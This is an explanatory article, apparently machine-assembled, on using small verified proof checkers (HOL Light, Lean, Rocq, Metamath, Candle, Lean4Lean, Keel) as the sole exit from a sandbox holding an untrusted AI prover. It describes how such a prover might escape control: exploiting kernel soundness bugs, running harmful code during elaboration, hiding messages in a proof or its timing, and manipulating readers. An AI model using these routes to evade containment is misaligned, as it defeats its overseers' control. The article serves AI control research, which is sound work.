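# Using small verified proof checkers to vet the output of a sandboxed AI prover

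## What a proof checker is and why an AI prover might be put behind one

A proof checker is a program that takes a mathematical statement and a proposed proof of it, and accepts or rejects the proof in the same way whoever wrote it. Engineers use proof checkers to verify hardware and critical software, where mistakes are expensive, and mathematicians use them to verify theorems. Since about 2010, some writers on AI safety have proposed that people who do not trust a powerful AI system could run it on an isolated computer, ask it only for proofs, and use a proof checker to control what comes out. This became a practical question in 2026, when AI systems began to deliver proofs too long for anyone to read, such as the 17 million lines on the Riemann Hypothesis described in Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

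### Formal proofs, proof assistants and kernels

A *formal proof* includes every step, even those that a proof in a mathematics journal leaves for its readers to supply. Each line is either an axiom, meaning a starting assumption on an agreed list, or follows from earlier lines by an agreed rule. Suppose the axioms are P, "if P then Q" and "if Q then R", and the only rule allows B to be written down once both A and "if A then B" have been. A formal proof of R then has five lines: the three axioms, then Q, then R. A program can check the proof by testing whether each line matches an axiom or follows from earlier lines by the rule. This only requires comparing symbols, so the program doesn't use the meanings of P, Q and R.

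Real theorems need far too many such lines for anyone to write by hand, so people use software called a *proof assistant*, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle or HOL Light. People, and lately AI systems, write definitions, statements and proofs in it using something close to a programming language. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) calls Lean the most popular of these languages among mathematicians and says he uses it mainly because it comes with Mathlib, a large library of verified mathematics.

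Most of a proof assistant is there for convenience. It supplies notation, finds routine steps, fills gaps, and produces a long low-level proof. A small part of the program, the *kernel*, then checks that proof, and only what the kernel accepts counts as proved. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes Lean's kernel as the small trusted component that every proof has to pass. This design limits the damage that programming errors can do. If the gap-filling code produces a wrong step, the kernel rejects it and the user loses only some time. If the kernel itself has a fault, it may accept a proof of something that does not follow from the axioms, which is called a *soundness bug*. In the worst case, the kernel accepts a proof of False, the statement that stands for a contradiction. In the logics that proof assistants use, anything can be proved from False, including both the Riemann Hypothesis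 and its negation.

A proof checker can also be a separate program written by other people for the same logic. Either way, an accepted proof is trustworthy only if the logic, the checker, the compiler that translated the checker into machine code, the operating system and the hardware all work. These make up the *trusted base*. Developers keep kernels small so that people can examine them more thoroughly.

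An AI model and a proof checker are very different kinds of program, as Hindustan Times points out, so using one to check the other is less circular than it may sound. The model is statistical and can make mistakes of any form, while the checker is conventional software that applies fixed rules literally.

The checker also needs a statement, which is written separately from the proof. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his Xena blog. He wrote a few lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false as he wrote it. Lean still compiles it because it is well-formed, and would reject only an attempted proof. This slip is fairly harmless, since nobody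 can prove the false version. A slip that made the statement easier to prove than the theorem would be worse, because a valid proof of it would pass.

### Why checking is easier than finding

Checking the five-line proof takes a handful of comparisons, and checking a proof ten times as long takes roughly ten times the work. Finding a proof by brute force takes far more. A computer stores a proof as a string of ones and zeros, and there are 2ⁿ strings of length n, so a search through every possible proof of only 1,000 bits (about 125 characters of text) would have to cover some 10³⁰¹ candidates. A commenter on *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), a post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, made this comparison, putting the work at about n steps to check one proof and about n × 2ⁿ to find one by brute force.

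Good provers do much better than brute force, but nobody knows a method that is always fast. Whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols is a question in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly confirm a "yes" when given the right certificate, which here is the proof. Whether a computer can always find such certificates quickly is the open problem of P versus NP. If proofs can be any length, then for any reasonably rich logic, no program can determine for every statement whether a proof exists. A prover may therefore search forever with no indication of whether a proof exists, while a checker only has to process a finite text.

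*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference at scale. Its participants asked whether each of 4,694 simple algebraic laws, of the same general type as x + y = y + x, implies each of the others, which makes 22,028,942 questions. One law implies another exactly when a finite chain of substitutions using the first law turns one side of the second into the other. A machine can easily check a given chain, but no algorithm can decide in every case whether one exists. The hardest case, a proof that one law does *not* imply another, took several months to find and formalise, and came to just over 4,000 lines of Lean.

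Earlier online collaborations in mathematics needed human moderators to review contributions, but no moderator could have reviewed this project's twenty million results. The organisers required contributions in Lean, which could verify them automatically, so they could accept proofs from many people and automated tools without vouching for any of them. This is decent evidence that a checker can replace trust in a proof's author. The evidence is weaker for hostile authors, because the project's volunteers wanted correct answers and had little reason to look for flaws in Lean.

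Checking a proof can take a lot of computation, even when it is easier than finding one. In a real proof assistant, one short step can require a long calculation, and the size of AI-written proofs has become a burden. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at 13 million lines of Lean that its AI had written to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He recounts on Xena that he could compile the code only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

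### The checker as the only exit

The safety proposal relies on this difference. People first write the theorem they want proved as a fixed formal statement, so that the AI system cannot choose which question it answers. They give the statement to the *prover*, the untrusted AI system, which runs in a *sandbox*, an isolated computer environment. Any candidate proof it finds goes to a proof checker outside the prover's control, and no person looks at the proof. If the checker rejects it, the operators delete it unread. If the checker accepts it, they can either release the proof or delete it and release only the verdict, a single bit of information.

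Christiano considered both options in his 2010 post, where the AI is a malevolent genie in a bottle and the checker is a magical filter. He thought it too dangerous to let the proof out, because a valid proof of the Riemann Hypothesis could still contain an encoded threat that tricks its readers into giving the genie more influence. If the filter reports only success or failure, the genie can send just one bit. He had the filter report after a fixed ten minutes so that the genie could not use the timing to send a message. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, a later post on LessWrong, makes the general argument that if only provably correct answers to a formal question can leave, the system can output either information that the question had already determined or nothing.

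The same design appears at the end of Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a dialogue by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. Alice proposes a series of restrictions on an AI that only answers questions, and Bob finds a flaw in each. She finally offers a system that proves predetermined theorems from the standard axioms of set theory (Zermelo-Fraenkel, or ZF) and sends the proofs to a verifier. The verifier outputs 0 or 1 and is then destroyed with thermite. Bob agrees that this might work but objects that the system is now useless.

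Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, approached the problem through existing software. They began with the "oracle AI" of the safety literature, a superintelligent system that only answers questions. Such a system could still do harm by manipulating the person who reads its answers, and Sarma and Hay list countermeasures that others had suggested, such as physical containment, limiting the answers to yes or no, and resetting the system after every question. Their own aim was narrower. They wanted a kind of question answering that programmers could start making robust immediately, and they chose mathematics.

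At the time, people used computer algebra systems such as Maple and Mathematica to answer mathematical questions. These systems return answers without proofs and go wrong in corner cases. For example, they give a formula for the integral of xⁿ with n + 1 in the denominator, which divides by zero when n = −1, although the correct answer in that case is ln x. Proof assistants avoid such errors but were poor at calculation, so Sarma and Hay argued for combining the two. One of their examples also shows the risk. Other researchers had linked the proof assistant Isabelle to Maple and obtained a proof by induction that n⁵ ≤ 5ⁿ for every whole number n from 5 upwards, with Maple expanding (x + 1)⁵. Neither program could do this alone. But confidence in the result should drop because Maple is less reliable than Isabelle, and Sarma and Hay could not say by how much it should drop. They discuss rebuilding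 the algebra inside a proof assistant, so that every simplification comes with its own proof. They also discuss writing proof checkers for the combined systems, since verifying a proof often takes much less work than generating it.

Sarma and Hay thought that robust mathematical components would leave a larger AI system with fewer weaknesses to exploit, but they did not propose a checker as the only exit from a sandbox. They set aside the language-based question answerers of their day because these were built in too many different ways to analyse rigorously. That choice turned out to be wrong, since the AI systems that write the long proofs of 2026 are language models. The mistake matters less if a checker examines every proof, because then nobody has to analyse the system that produced it.

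### The argument in five premises

Set out as an argument, the case for putting a prover behind a checker has five premises.

1. The logic is consistent, which means that its rules do not allow a proof of False.
2. The checker accepts only what the logic allows.
3. The checker examines the submitted proof of the intended statement, and the prover's code has not interfered with the statement, the proof or the checking.
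4. The statement means what its readers think it means.
5. Nothing else of consequence leaves the sandbox.

Therefore people can rely on an accepted output, and release it, without trusting the prover.

The checker's logic needs to be consistent, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* covers, no sufficiently strong theory can prove its own consistency (unless it is inconsistent, in which case it proves everything). Logicians can only prove one logic consistent by assuming that another is, usually set theory, which mathematicians have used for a century without finding a contradiction. Even a consistent logic can prove false statements. Consistency is enough to trust a proof of a claim such as "no whole number has this property" if a computer could confirm any counterexample by calculation, because the logic could then prove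 the counterexample too and would contradict itself. For many other claims, the reader has to believe that the axioms are true as well as consistent.

Ordinary programming mistakes can make the premise about the checker false. They matter more when the prover is hostile, because a bug so obscure that no honest user meets it in ten years may be the first thing such a prover looks for. According to Breitner, AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and people began to wonder whether an AI agent would rather exploit a bug than write a real proof. He had not yet seen an agent try this unless someone explicitly asked it to.

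A Lean proof arrives as a program, so the prover's code could interfere with the computer that checks it. *Elaboration*, the step that turns the source text into low-level terms for the kernel, can run arbitrary code. Buzzard compiled Anthropic's 13 million lines in a sandbox because AI-generated code could in theory delete all his files. A *proof export* avoids this particular danger because it is a plain data file of statements and proof terms, with no code to run.

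A failure of meaning is called *misformalisation*. No checker can catch it, because a checker has access only to the formal statement and not to what its author meant. The last premise concerns *output channels*, the routes by which information from the prover can reach the outside. These include the wording of the proof, the time it takes to arrive, and whether one arrives at all.

The conclusion makes two claims that need different support. Whether people can rely on an accepted output depends on the logic, the checker, the handling of the proof and the meaning of the statement. Whether they can safely release it also depends on the output channels, because even a flawless proof of a true theorem may carry something besides the theorem. Mathematicians already test whether a proof can be relied on. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) applies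 four criteria to an AI-written proof: that the statement is correct, that the code compiles, that it proves this very statement, and that the proof is valid. No criterion covers what else the proof might carry, and adding one would have been too late to prevent its release, because the proof's author had published all of it the day before.

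## How a small kernel decides what counts as a proof

A checker that accepts only what the logic allows must examine every step of every proof. Developers have two classic ways to arrange this. They can let only the proof assistant's kernel create theorems, or have the proof assistant write out the whole proof for a separate program to check.

### Theorems that only the kernel can create

In 1972 the British computer scientist Robin Milner designed a proof checker called Stanford LCF (for "Logic for Computable Functions"). It stored every proof, and these quickly filled the memory (Harrison, *HOL Light Tutorial*, 2017). Dozens of researchers shared the laboratory's computer, which could address little more than one megabyte (Paulson, *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, 2022).

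After moving to Edinburgh, Milner designed a successor that did not store proofs. Its users wrote their proof procedures in a new programming language, ML, in which every theorem was a value of a type called `thm`. This type was *abstract*, meaning that code outside the kernel could hold a theorem, copy it and look up its contents, but could get a new one only by calling the kernel's functions. Each function carried out one rule of the logic. A buggy procedure might therefore crash or run forever, but it could not produce a theorem that didn't follow from the rules.

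In this *LCF design*, the proof exists only while the system is carrying it out. Harrison repeats a comparison by Mike Gordon, who built the first HOL system and likened this to a lecturer rubbing out the early steps on a blackboard to make room for later ones. *Memories* (Paulson, 2022) credits the computer scientist Talia Ringer with the name "ephemeral proof objects".

HOL Light, which John Harrison wrote in OCaml, a descendant of ML, shows how little code the design needs. Its kernel, *fusion.ml* (2012), represents a theorem as a list of assumptions and a conclusion. Logicians write A ⊢ p for "p follows from the assumptions A", and ⊢ p when there are no assumptions. Code inside the kernel can combine any list with any conclusion. Code anywhere else that tries to do this, for example to make the theorem ⊢ False, will not compile.

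The kernel has ten rules, which Harrison lists in full in *HOL Light*. They deal only with functions, equality, assumptions and substitution, and HOL Light defines everything else from these. For instance, it defines False as "every proposition holds", so any other statement follows from False. Three axioms complete the logic. Roughly, a function is determined by its values, one can choose an element from any non-empty collection, and an infinite collection exists. The kernel also has a function that adds any statement, including False, as a further axiom and records it in a list, so anyone who relies on a HOL Light theorem has to check that list too.

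### A worked example: from a = b to b = a

None of the ten rules allows a user to turn an equation round directly. In the file *equal.ml*, Harrison (2017) builds this step outside the kernel from three of the rules:

- REFL takes any term t and returns ⊢ t = t.
- MK_COMB takes ⊢ f = g and ⊢ x = y, where f and g are functions, and returns ⊢ f(x) = g(y).
- EQ_MP takes ⊢ p = q and ⊢ p, where p and q are statements, and returns ⊢ q.

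HOL Light treats the equals sign as a function. It stores a = b as (=) applied first to a and then to b. The intermediate expression (=) a is also a function, which takes any x and returns the statement a = x.

| Step | Rule and inputs | Theorem | What the kernel checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Given | ⊢ a = b | Nothing, since this is already a theorem |
| 2 | REFL on a | ⊢ a = a | Nothing further, since it checked the types in a when it built the term |
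| 3 | REFL on (=) | ⊢ (=) = (=) | Nothing further, for the same reason |
| 4 | MK_COMB on 3 and 1 | ⊢ (=) a = (=) b | Both inputs are equations, and (=) takes arguments of a's type |
| 5 | MK_COMB on 4 and 2 | ⊢ (a = a) = (b = a) | Both inputs are equations, and (=) a takes arguments of a's type |
| 6 | EQ_MP on 5 and 2 | ⊢ b = a | Theorem 5 is an equation, and its left side is the statement of theorem 2 |

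If a = b depends on assumptions, the kernel keeps them in the final theorem, so a user cannot lose them.

If Harrison had mistakenly passed ⊢ b = b to EQ_MP in the last step, the kernel would have compared b = b with the left side of theorem 5, a = a, and stopped with an error. Nobody therefore has to trust the code that chose the steps, even in much larger procedures. Harrison's procedure for proving inequalities between real numbers takes several dozen pages of code, but he says a bug in it would cause an error or, at worst, return a true theorem other than the one the user wanted.

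### Proofs that a stranger can recheck

The other design is named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, who created an early proof checker called AUTOMATH. A system meets the *de Bruijn criterion* if it produces a complete low-level proof that a separate, simple program can check. Paulson gives Rocq as an example, and Lean works in the same way. In both, a proof is an expression in the logic's language, and its type is the statement it proves. For example, a proof of "if P then P" is a function that takes a proof of P and returns it unchanged. The checker then verifies a proof much as a compiler checks whether a program uses its data consistently.

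Paulson explains that the main attraction of storing a proof is that someone who completely distrusts it can write the checker, and then has to trust only the logic and their own program. The drawback, which troubled Milner in 1972, is the memory the stored proof takes up. Computers now have far more memory, but proofs have also grown.

The two designs differ a great deal when the prover is hostile. In an LCF-style system, the proof is a program that runs alongside the kernel, and only the programming language separates them. Harrison acknowledges that the guarantee rests on OCaml's type checking as well as on the ten rules. In January 2012, Schmalz asked on the Isabelle mailing list whether any proof assistant offered stronger guarantees than Isabelle. Mark Adams, who wrote a small proof assistant called HOL Zero, replied that he could prove False in HOL Light in about five lines of code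 without leaving a trace. The general weaknesses he listed in such systems included an OCaml function that overrides the type system and text strings that a program could alter after creating them, neither of which involves a mistake in the ten rules.

Adams's remedy was to record the proof and export it to another system. Harrison describes an add-on to HOL Light, by Steven Obua, that does this by writing each proof to a file for a separate checker. An LCF-style system can therefore also meet the de Bruijn criterion if its users store the proofs that Milner wanted to throw away. The extra storage seems well worth it when a checker is vetting an AI prover's output.

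### How large the kernels are

Published kernel sizes vary partly because people count lines differently. Adams put HOL Light's kernel at about 500 lines, "depending on exactly how you count the lines". The 2012 file has 671 lines in total. In *HOL Light*, pqnelson counted 396 lines in a September 2016 version, excluding 128 blank lines and 148 lines of comments, out of 672 in total. These figures are consistent. The Lean and Rocq figures below come from Broekhoff's student slides, *Don't trust, verify* (2025), which give no counting method, so they allow only a rough comparison.

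| Checker | Lines of code | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| A Metamath checker | About 350 of Python | A commonly quoted figure with no counting method |
| HOL Light's kernel | 396 of OCaml | pqnelson's count without blank lines and comments |
| Lean 4's kernel | About 6,500 of C++ | Broekhoff's rounded figure |
| Rocq's kernel | About 20,000 of OCaml and 10,000 of C | Broekhoff's rounded figures |

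Adams adds that most other LCF-style kernels had a few thousand lines in 2012. He says HOL Light's kernel is smaller partly because, with one exception, it leaves out any rule that users can derive from the others.

The smallest counts are also incomplete. HOL Light's kernel relies on a second file of general-purpose functions for handling lists and looking up entries, and a mistake in one of those could be as serious as a mistake in a rule. The count excludes that file, OCaml itself, and the code that displays theorems to the user.

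Metamath, a minimal language for formal proofs, keeps its checker small by giving it essentially one operation. The checker substitutes expressions for the variables in an earlier statement and compares the result with what the proof needs. The file it checks contains both the axioms and the definitions. The checker treats definitions as further axioms, without testing whether they introduce a contradiction. HOL Light's kernel does run such a test. Metamath's checker is therefore smaller partly because it leaves that test to someone reading the file or to another program.

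### What makes a kernel grow

HOL Light users construct numbers, lists and trees out of functions and equality, mostly with code outside the kernel. Rocq and Lean have richer logics that provide more of these structures directly, but each extra feature adds to the code that users must trust.

The largest addition is *inductive types*, which users define by listing the ways to make their members. A natural number, for example, is either 0 or the successor of another natural number. For each definition, the kernel must supply the matching principle of induction, and it must reject definitions that would make the logic inconsistent. Suppose the kernel allowed a type T in which every member contains a function from T to proofs of False. Write c(f) for the member that contains the function f, and let g be the function that takes c(f) and applies f to c(f). The result is a proof of False, so g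 is itself a function from T to proofs of False, and c(g) is a member of T. Applying g to c(g) then gives a proof of False with no assumptions. To prevent this, the kernel rejects any type whose members contain functions that take that type as input.

*Nested* inductive types make that check harder. If a user defines a tree as a node with a list of smaller trees, the type "tree" appears inside the type "list", so the kernel must also account for how lists work.

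Rocq and Lean can also treat types as objects, but a type of all types, including itself, would lead to a contradiction related to Russell's paradox. Both systems avoid this by giving types numbered *universe levels*, so that a collection of types always has a higher level than its members. Levels can contain variables, so the kernel has to check, for instance, whether the larger of u and v + 1 is at most w.

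Recursive definitions can also introduce contradictions. If a kernel allowed a function on the natural numbers with f(n) = f(n) + 1, anyone could subtract f(n) from both sides and conclude that 0 = 1. Rocq's kernel checks that each recursive call works on a smaller part of the input. Lean's kernel doesn't need this termination check, because code outside the kernel first rewrites recursive definitions in terms of induction. HOL Light's kernel uses a much simpler test. It rejects any definition whose right-hand side contains free variables, and f counts as a free variable when it appears in its own definition. Users who want recursion have to prove that a suitable function exists.

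Features for organising large developments can also end up in the kernel. Rocq has a module system, in which a package of definitions and theorems can take another package as a parameter, and its kernel has to check that the packages fit together. Older versions of HOL kept definitions and theorems in "theory files" on disk. Konrad Slind, who developed one of those versions, pointed out to Harrison that much of the code's complexity came from supporting these files. They dropped the files, and Slind's new core, which grew into HOL Light, was a few hundred lines long.

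Kernels also grow for the sake of speed. In an introduction that Broekhoff reproduces, Mario Carneiro, who studies Lean's logic, explains that Lean's designers wanted a leaner kernel than Rocq's, in part because soundness bugs were periodically reported in Rocq. But Lean 4's kernel gained fast arithmetic on large numbers, nested inductive types and a built-in way to extract fields from a record, and some soundness bugs came in during the same rewrite. Carneiro regards most of the additions as only abbreviations, but nested inductive types change the theory enough that his earlier proof of Lean's consistency no longer applies directly.

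### Smaller checkers and longer proofs

People accept these additions because a very small kernel makes proofs longer. The exception Adams mentions, HOL Light's rule TRANS, takes ⊢ a = b and ⊢ b = c and returns ⊢ a = c. According to a comment in the HOL Light source, the rule is derivable but included for efficiency. Without it, a user would need three steps instead of one: apply REFL to (=) a, use MK_COMB with ⊢ b = c to get ⊢ (a = b) = (a = c), and then use EQ_MP with ⊢ a = b. Long calculations chain thousands of equations together, so a few extra lines in the kernel save many steps, but Adams warns that each derivable rule in a kernel adds to the risk of an error.

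Arithmetic involves a larger trade-off of the same kind. HOL Light represents a number by its binary digits and derives every calculation from the rules. Two numbers of 1,000 decimal digits have about 3,300 binary digits each, so multiplying them by the school method involves about 11 million pairs of digits. A derivation that handled these pairs one at a time would need at least as many inferences. Lean's kernel can do the multiplication with one call to specialised code. This makes the proof very short, but everyone who relies on it has to trust that code.

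Rich logics also make the checker's task less predictable. Lean's kernel often has to decide by calculation alone whether two expressions are equal, and no algorithm can do this in every case. Broekhoff shows why with a function whose calculation continues as long as a given program runs, so deciding the equality would require deciding whether that program ever stops. The kernel uses an approximation that misses some equalities. It may find that x equals y and y equals z, but not that x equals z. This is safe because it only makes the kernel reject some valid proofs. But some calculations in such a logic never finish, so a checker that vets an untrusted prover needs a time limit.

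Checking can be fast even in a simple logic. A Metamath proof spells out every substitution, so the checker has nothing to search for or calculate, and the 350-line program reportedly checks about 40,000 theorems in a few seconds. The drawback is mostly that the proofs are long and laborious to write. This matters less when a machine that can produce millions of lines is writing them, which is a reason to choose a simpler logic for an AI prover than mathematicians would choose for themselves.

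### Whether small means safe

A small kernel has fewer places for a mistake, and one person can read all of it. The slides *HOL Light* claim that a theorem prover becomes dramatically more reliable when its correctness depends on only a small amount of code. Pollack's *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1997) reports a remark by J Moore about NQTHM, the prover he wrote with Robert Boyer. For some years its code was longer than all the proofs it had checked, so a sceptic would have done better to read the proofs. By contrast, the 13 million lines of AI-written proof on Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic sent to Buzzard are about 2,000 times as long as Lean's kernel.

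A reader can miss an error even in a short piece of code. For example, the statement "there is a number x different from y" is true for any number y, so a rule of the logic lets a user replace y with another expression. If the kernel replaced y with x, it would produce "there is a number x different from x", which is false. To avoid this, it has to rename the original x before it substitutes. HOL Light does this in a function of about twenty lines, and Adams thought that most or perhaps all HOL systems had had problems with such operations at some stage.

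Adams also gives a reason to trust larger kernels. People had used them so much by 2012 that he thought their remaining risk was probably quite small. On this view, a 6,500-line kernel that thousands of people use every day may be more trustworthy than a new 350-line checker that hardly anyone has run or examined.

The value of a long record of heavy use depends on who the users are. In the thread that Schmalz started, Paulson said he had never seen a soundness bug spoil a piece of work, though he had seen many spoilt by unrealistic models, wrong axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties. Adams replied that formal proof was still largely confined to universities and a few specialist companies. Once businesses outsourced it, he expected commercial pressure to tempt some contractors into exploiting soundness bugs. A hostile AI prover is much more like Adams's contractors than Paulson's colleagues,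 so for a sandboxed prover, a kernel small enough to examine completely matters more than a long record of ordinary use.

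## Proving the checker itself correct

Someone who reads a whole kernel may still miss a mistake such as a forgotten renaming of a variable. Some researchers have therefore treated the checker as a program like any other and used a proof assistant to prove that it works. The result is a *verified checker*, but people use "verified" for three separate claims:

- The logic is consistent.
- The algorithm follows the logic, so it accepts only what the rules allow.
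- The machine code follows the algorithm, so the processor does what the algorithm describes.

Each claim can be true without the others. A checker for an inconsistent logic will accept a proof of False even if its program has no bugs, and a faulty program may accept one even if the logic is consistent. In the argument for putting a prover behind a checker, consistency is the first premise, and the claims about the algorithm and the machine code together form the second.

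### Proving HOL consistent, or nearly

Harrison, in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, used HOL Light to verify a model of its own kernel, which he concedes "looks impossible or useless at first sight". Gödel's second incompleteness theorem stops HOL (higher-order logic, the logic of HOL Light) from proving its own consistency. The obvious way round this is to use a proof assistant with a stronger logic. Harrison stayed with HOL Light because he knew it best, and proved two results close to the one that Gödel's theorem forbids:

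- HOL with one extra axiom about sets proves that HOL is consistent.
- HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.

Both proofs construct a *model*, which assigns a set of values to every type in the logic. Harrison shows that the axioms are true in the model and that each rule derives only true statements from true statements. The statement "false" isn't true in the model, so the rules can't derive it from the axioms.

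The difficulty is finding enough sets. HOL starts from two types, `bool`, which has two members, and `ind`, the type of "individuals", and it can form the type of functions between any two types. The axiom of infinity makes `ind` infinite. Without it, `ind` can have a single member, and then every type is finite. There are 4 functions from `bool` to `bool`, 16 functions from those 4 to `bool`, and so on. All these finite sets fit inside the natural numbers, which full HOL can construct, so full HOL can build the model.

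With the axiom of infinity, `ind` is at least as large as the set of natural numbers. The type of functions from `ind` to `bool` is larger, the type of functions from that type to `bool` is larger again, and so on without end. The model needs one set larger than all of these, and HOL can't prove that there is one. To supply it, Harrison adds an axiom that some set is larger than the natural numbers and also larger than the collection of all subsets of any set smaller than itself. Ordinary ZF set theory proves that such a set exists, so a mathematician who accepts ZF has no reason to doubt the axiom.

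Neither result is quite what a sceptic wants, but Harrison argues that they cover most of the problems people worry about. Almost all the implementation bugs in HOL Light and its relatives had involved renaming variables, and such bugs lead to a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity.

One of his examples shows why. HOL identifies a variable by both its name and its type, so an x of type `bool` and an x of type α, where α can stand for any type, are different variables. A function that takes the x of type `bool` and returns the x of type α ignores its input, so HOL can prove that it gives the same result for True as for False. If a user then replaces α with `bool` and the kernel doesn't rename either variable, the two become one and the function returns its input. The theorem becomes True = False. This contradiction doesn't involve infinite sets, so a kernel with the bug would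 be inconsistent even without the axiom of infinity, and Harrison's proof would have failed.

Harrison's proof has two important gaps. It covers a copy of the kernel that he transcribed by hand into HOL, and in places the copy differs from the OCaml code. For instance, the code for replacing type variables saves time by testing whether two expressions occupy the same place in memory, a test that has no counterpart in the logic. He also left out the rules for defining new constants and types, although these had caused trouble before. Early versions of HOL accepted definitions in which a type variable appeared on the right-hand side but not in the type of the new constant. A user could define c as "any two members of α are equal", then prove c true by replacing α with a one-member type and false by replacing it with `bool`.

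### From the rules to machine code

*HOL with Definitions* (Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, 2014) extended Harrison's work to definitions and to a kernel that runs. *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, by the same group, is a fuller version.

Kumar and colleagues worked around Gödel's theorem by separating soundness from consistency. A rule is *sound* if its conclusion is true in every model in which its premises are true. This can hold even if no model exists, so one can prove in HOL that all of HOL's rules are sound. Only consistency requires a model. Harrison had added an axiom to get one. Kumar and colleagues instead listed the properties a universe of sets must have and proved their theorems for any universe with those properties.

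A list like this could contradict itself, and then no universe would satisfy the theorems' assumptions. To guard against this, they constructed a universe that has every property on the list except the existence of an infinite set. Each set in it is a natural number whose binary digits record its members. For example, 5 is 101 in binary, with ones in positions 0 and 2, so its members are the sets 0 and 2.

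Kumar and colleagues then rewrote the kernel's functions inside HOL, following the OCaml code closely, and proved that the functions return only theorems that the rules allow. They used an automatic tool to translate the functions into CakeML, a language similar to OCaml that has a formal definition of what every program does. For each function, the tool generates a proof that the translation behaves like the original, so nobody has to trust the tool. Together, these proofs show that every theorem the CakeML kernel produces from valid inputs is true in any universe of sets with the listed properties.

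That result covers the algorithm and the CakeML source code. Kumar and colleagues still had to prove that code outside the kernel cannot forge a theorem, and to compile the whole system with CakeML's verified compiler. The project eventually led to Candle, a version of HOL Light verified down to machine code.

Even with a proof that reaches machine code, users of such a system still have to trust several things:

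- A universe of sets with the listed properties exists, including an infinite set.
- The definitions used in the proof are right, including what a HOL statement means and how the processor behaves.
- HOL4, the proof assistant that checked the proofs, did not accept a false one. HOL4 belongs to the same family as HOL Light and is itself unverified.
- The hardware works, and so does the software that loads the checker and passes its input and output.

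This is a much better list to trust than a kernel's source code, a compiler and a programming language's type system. Someone checking an AI prover's output in HOL would have a formal proof that the checker is correct, though that proof would still depend on everything in the list.

### Lean, Rocq and Metamath Zero

Nobody has yet done as much for Lean, the language used for the long AI-written proofs of 2026. Its logic has inductive types, universe levels and equality by calculation, which all make verification harder. The main attempt is Lean4Lean (Carneiro, 2026), a complete checker for Lean, written in Lean, with a partial proof that it is correct. The work has already revealed one soundness bug.

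Carneiro's earlier proof, done on paper, shows that Lean 3's logic is consistent if standard set theory remains consistent after adding any finite number of *inaccessible cardinals*, infinite sets so large that standard set theory cannot prove they exist. The proof does not directly cover Lean 4. According to *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (POPL, 2026), the abstract of a January conference talk, nobody has formalised the soundness proof.

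To prove the claim about the algorithm, Carneiro needs some form of *unique typing*, the property that any two types of the same expression are equal by the logic's own rules. Lean's kernel often works out a type for an expression and then relies on it, which is safe if unique typing holds. Carneiro thought he had proved this property in his earlier work, but one step was wrong. He had divided the typing rules' results into numbered levels, and the proof works only if a substitution that combines levels i and j stays within the higher of the two. In fact, it can reach level i + j. He still believes that unique typing holds, and consistency doesn't depend on it, but for now he lists it as a conjecture, along with several related properties.

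Carneiro has verified some representative functions of his checker. He didn't have to prove that the checker always finishes, which Lean probably couldn't prove about itself, because the checker stops with an error after 1,000 nested calls of certain functions. That limit is high enough to check all of Mathlib.

The largest theoretical gap concerns inductive types. The checker handles them in practice, but Carneiro has not yet formally specified which new equations a valid inductive definition should add to the logic. This gap matters because a correctness proof that does not cover inductive types could not have ruled out a bug that Lean's developers learned of in July 2026. The kernel mishandled nested inductive types, which allowed a short proof of False (Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*).

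Completing Lean4Lean would not verify the C++ kernel that most Lean users run. Carneiro made Lean4Lean follow the C++ code closely, so that a proof about one would be strong evidence about the other. Most of the bugs and oddities he found in his own version were also in the C++ kernel.

Rocq has a similar project, MetaRocq, which Carneiro describes as a formalisation of Rocq's theory in Rocq together with a verified kernel. He also credits it with finding a bug in Rocq. MetaRocq's soundness proof assumes that calculations in the logic always finish. Rocq probably can't prove this about itself because of Gödel's theorem.

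Metamath Zero, another of Carneiro's projects, starts from a much simpler logic in the tradition of Metamath. Its goal is a checker small enough for people to prove correct down to the machine code.

### Keel: a verified checker for Linux

In *Keel*, published in November 2026, Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte of Rutgers University describe a verified checker built to handle submissions from attackers. They designed it to run inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.

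Linux lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, into its core. Before running one, Linux analyses it to make sure that it will finish and stay within its allowed memory. The analysis is rough and rejects some safe programs. For example, a program with 800 bytes of space might write n bytes at the start and then at most 800 − n bytes after them. This is safe for every n from 0 to 800. But Linux tracks the starting point and length of the second write separately. Since each could be as large as 800, it calculates that the write might reach byte 1,600 and rejects the program.

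BCF (eBPF Certificate Framework) lets users answer such a rejection with a proof. Linux generates a formula stating that the program reaches this point and the safety check fails. An untrusted program outside the core then searches for a proof that the formula is contradictory, and a checker inside the core checks that proof. This closely resembles the arrangement proposed for an AI prover, since the trusted side sets the statement to be proved and anyone may have written the proof.

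BCF's own checker was about 5,000 lines of unverified C. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs while formalising it. The simplest bug made the checker accept any equation, even a false one, from certain kinds of step. These steps were common in honest proofs, making up 7.2% of all steps in one set of tests.

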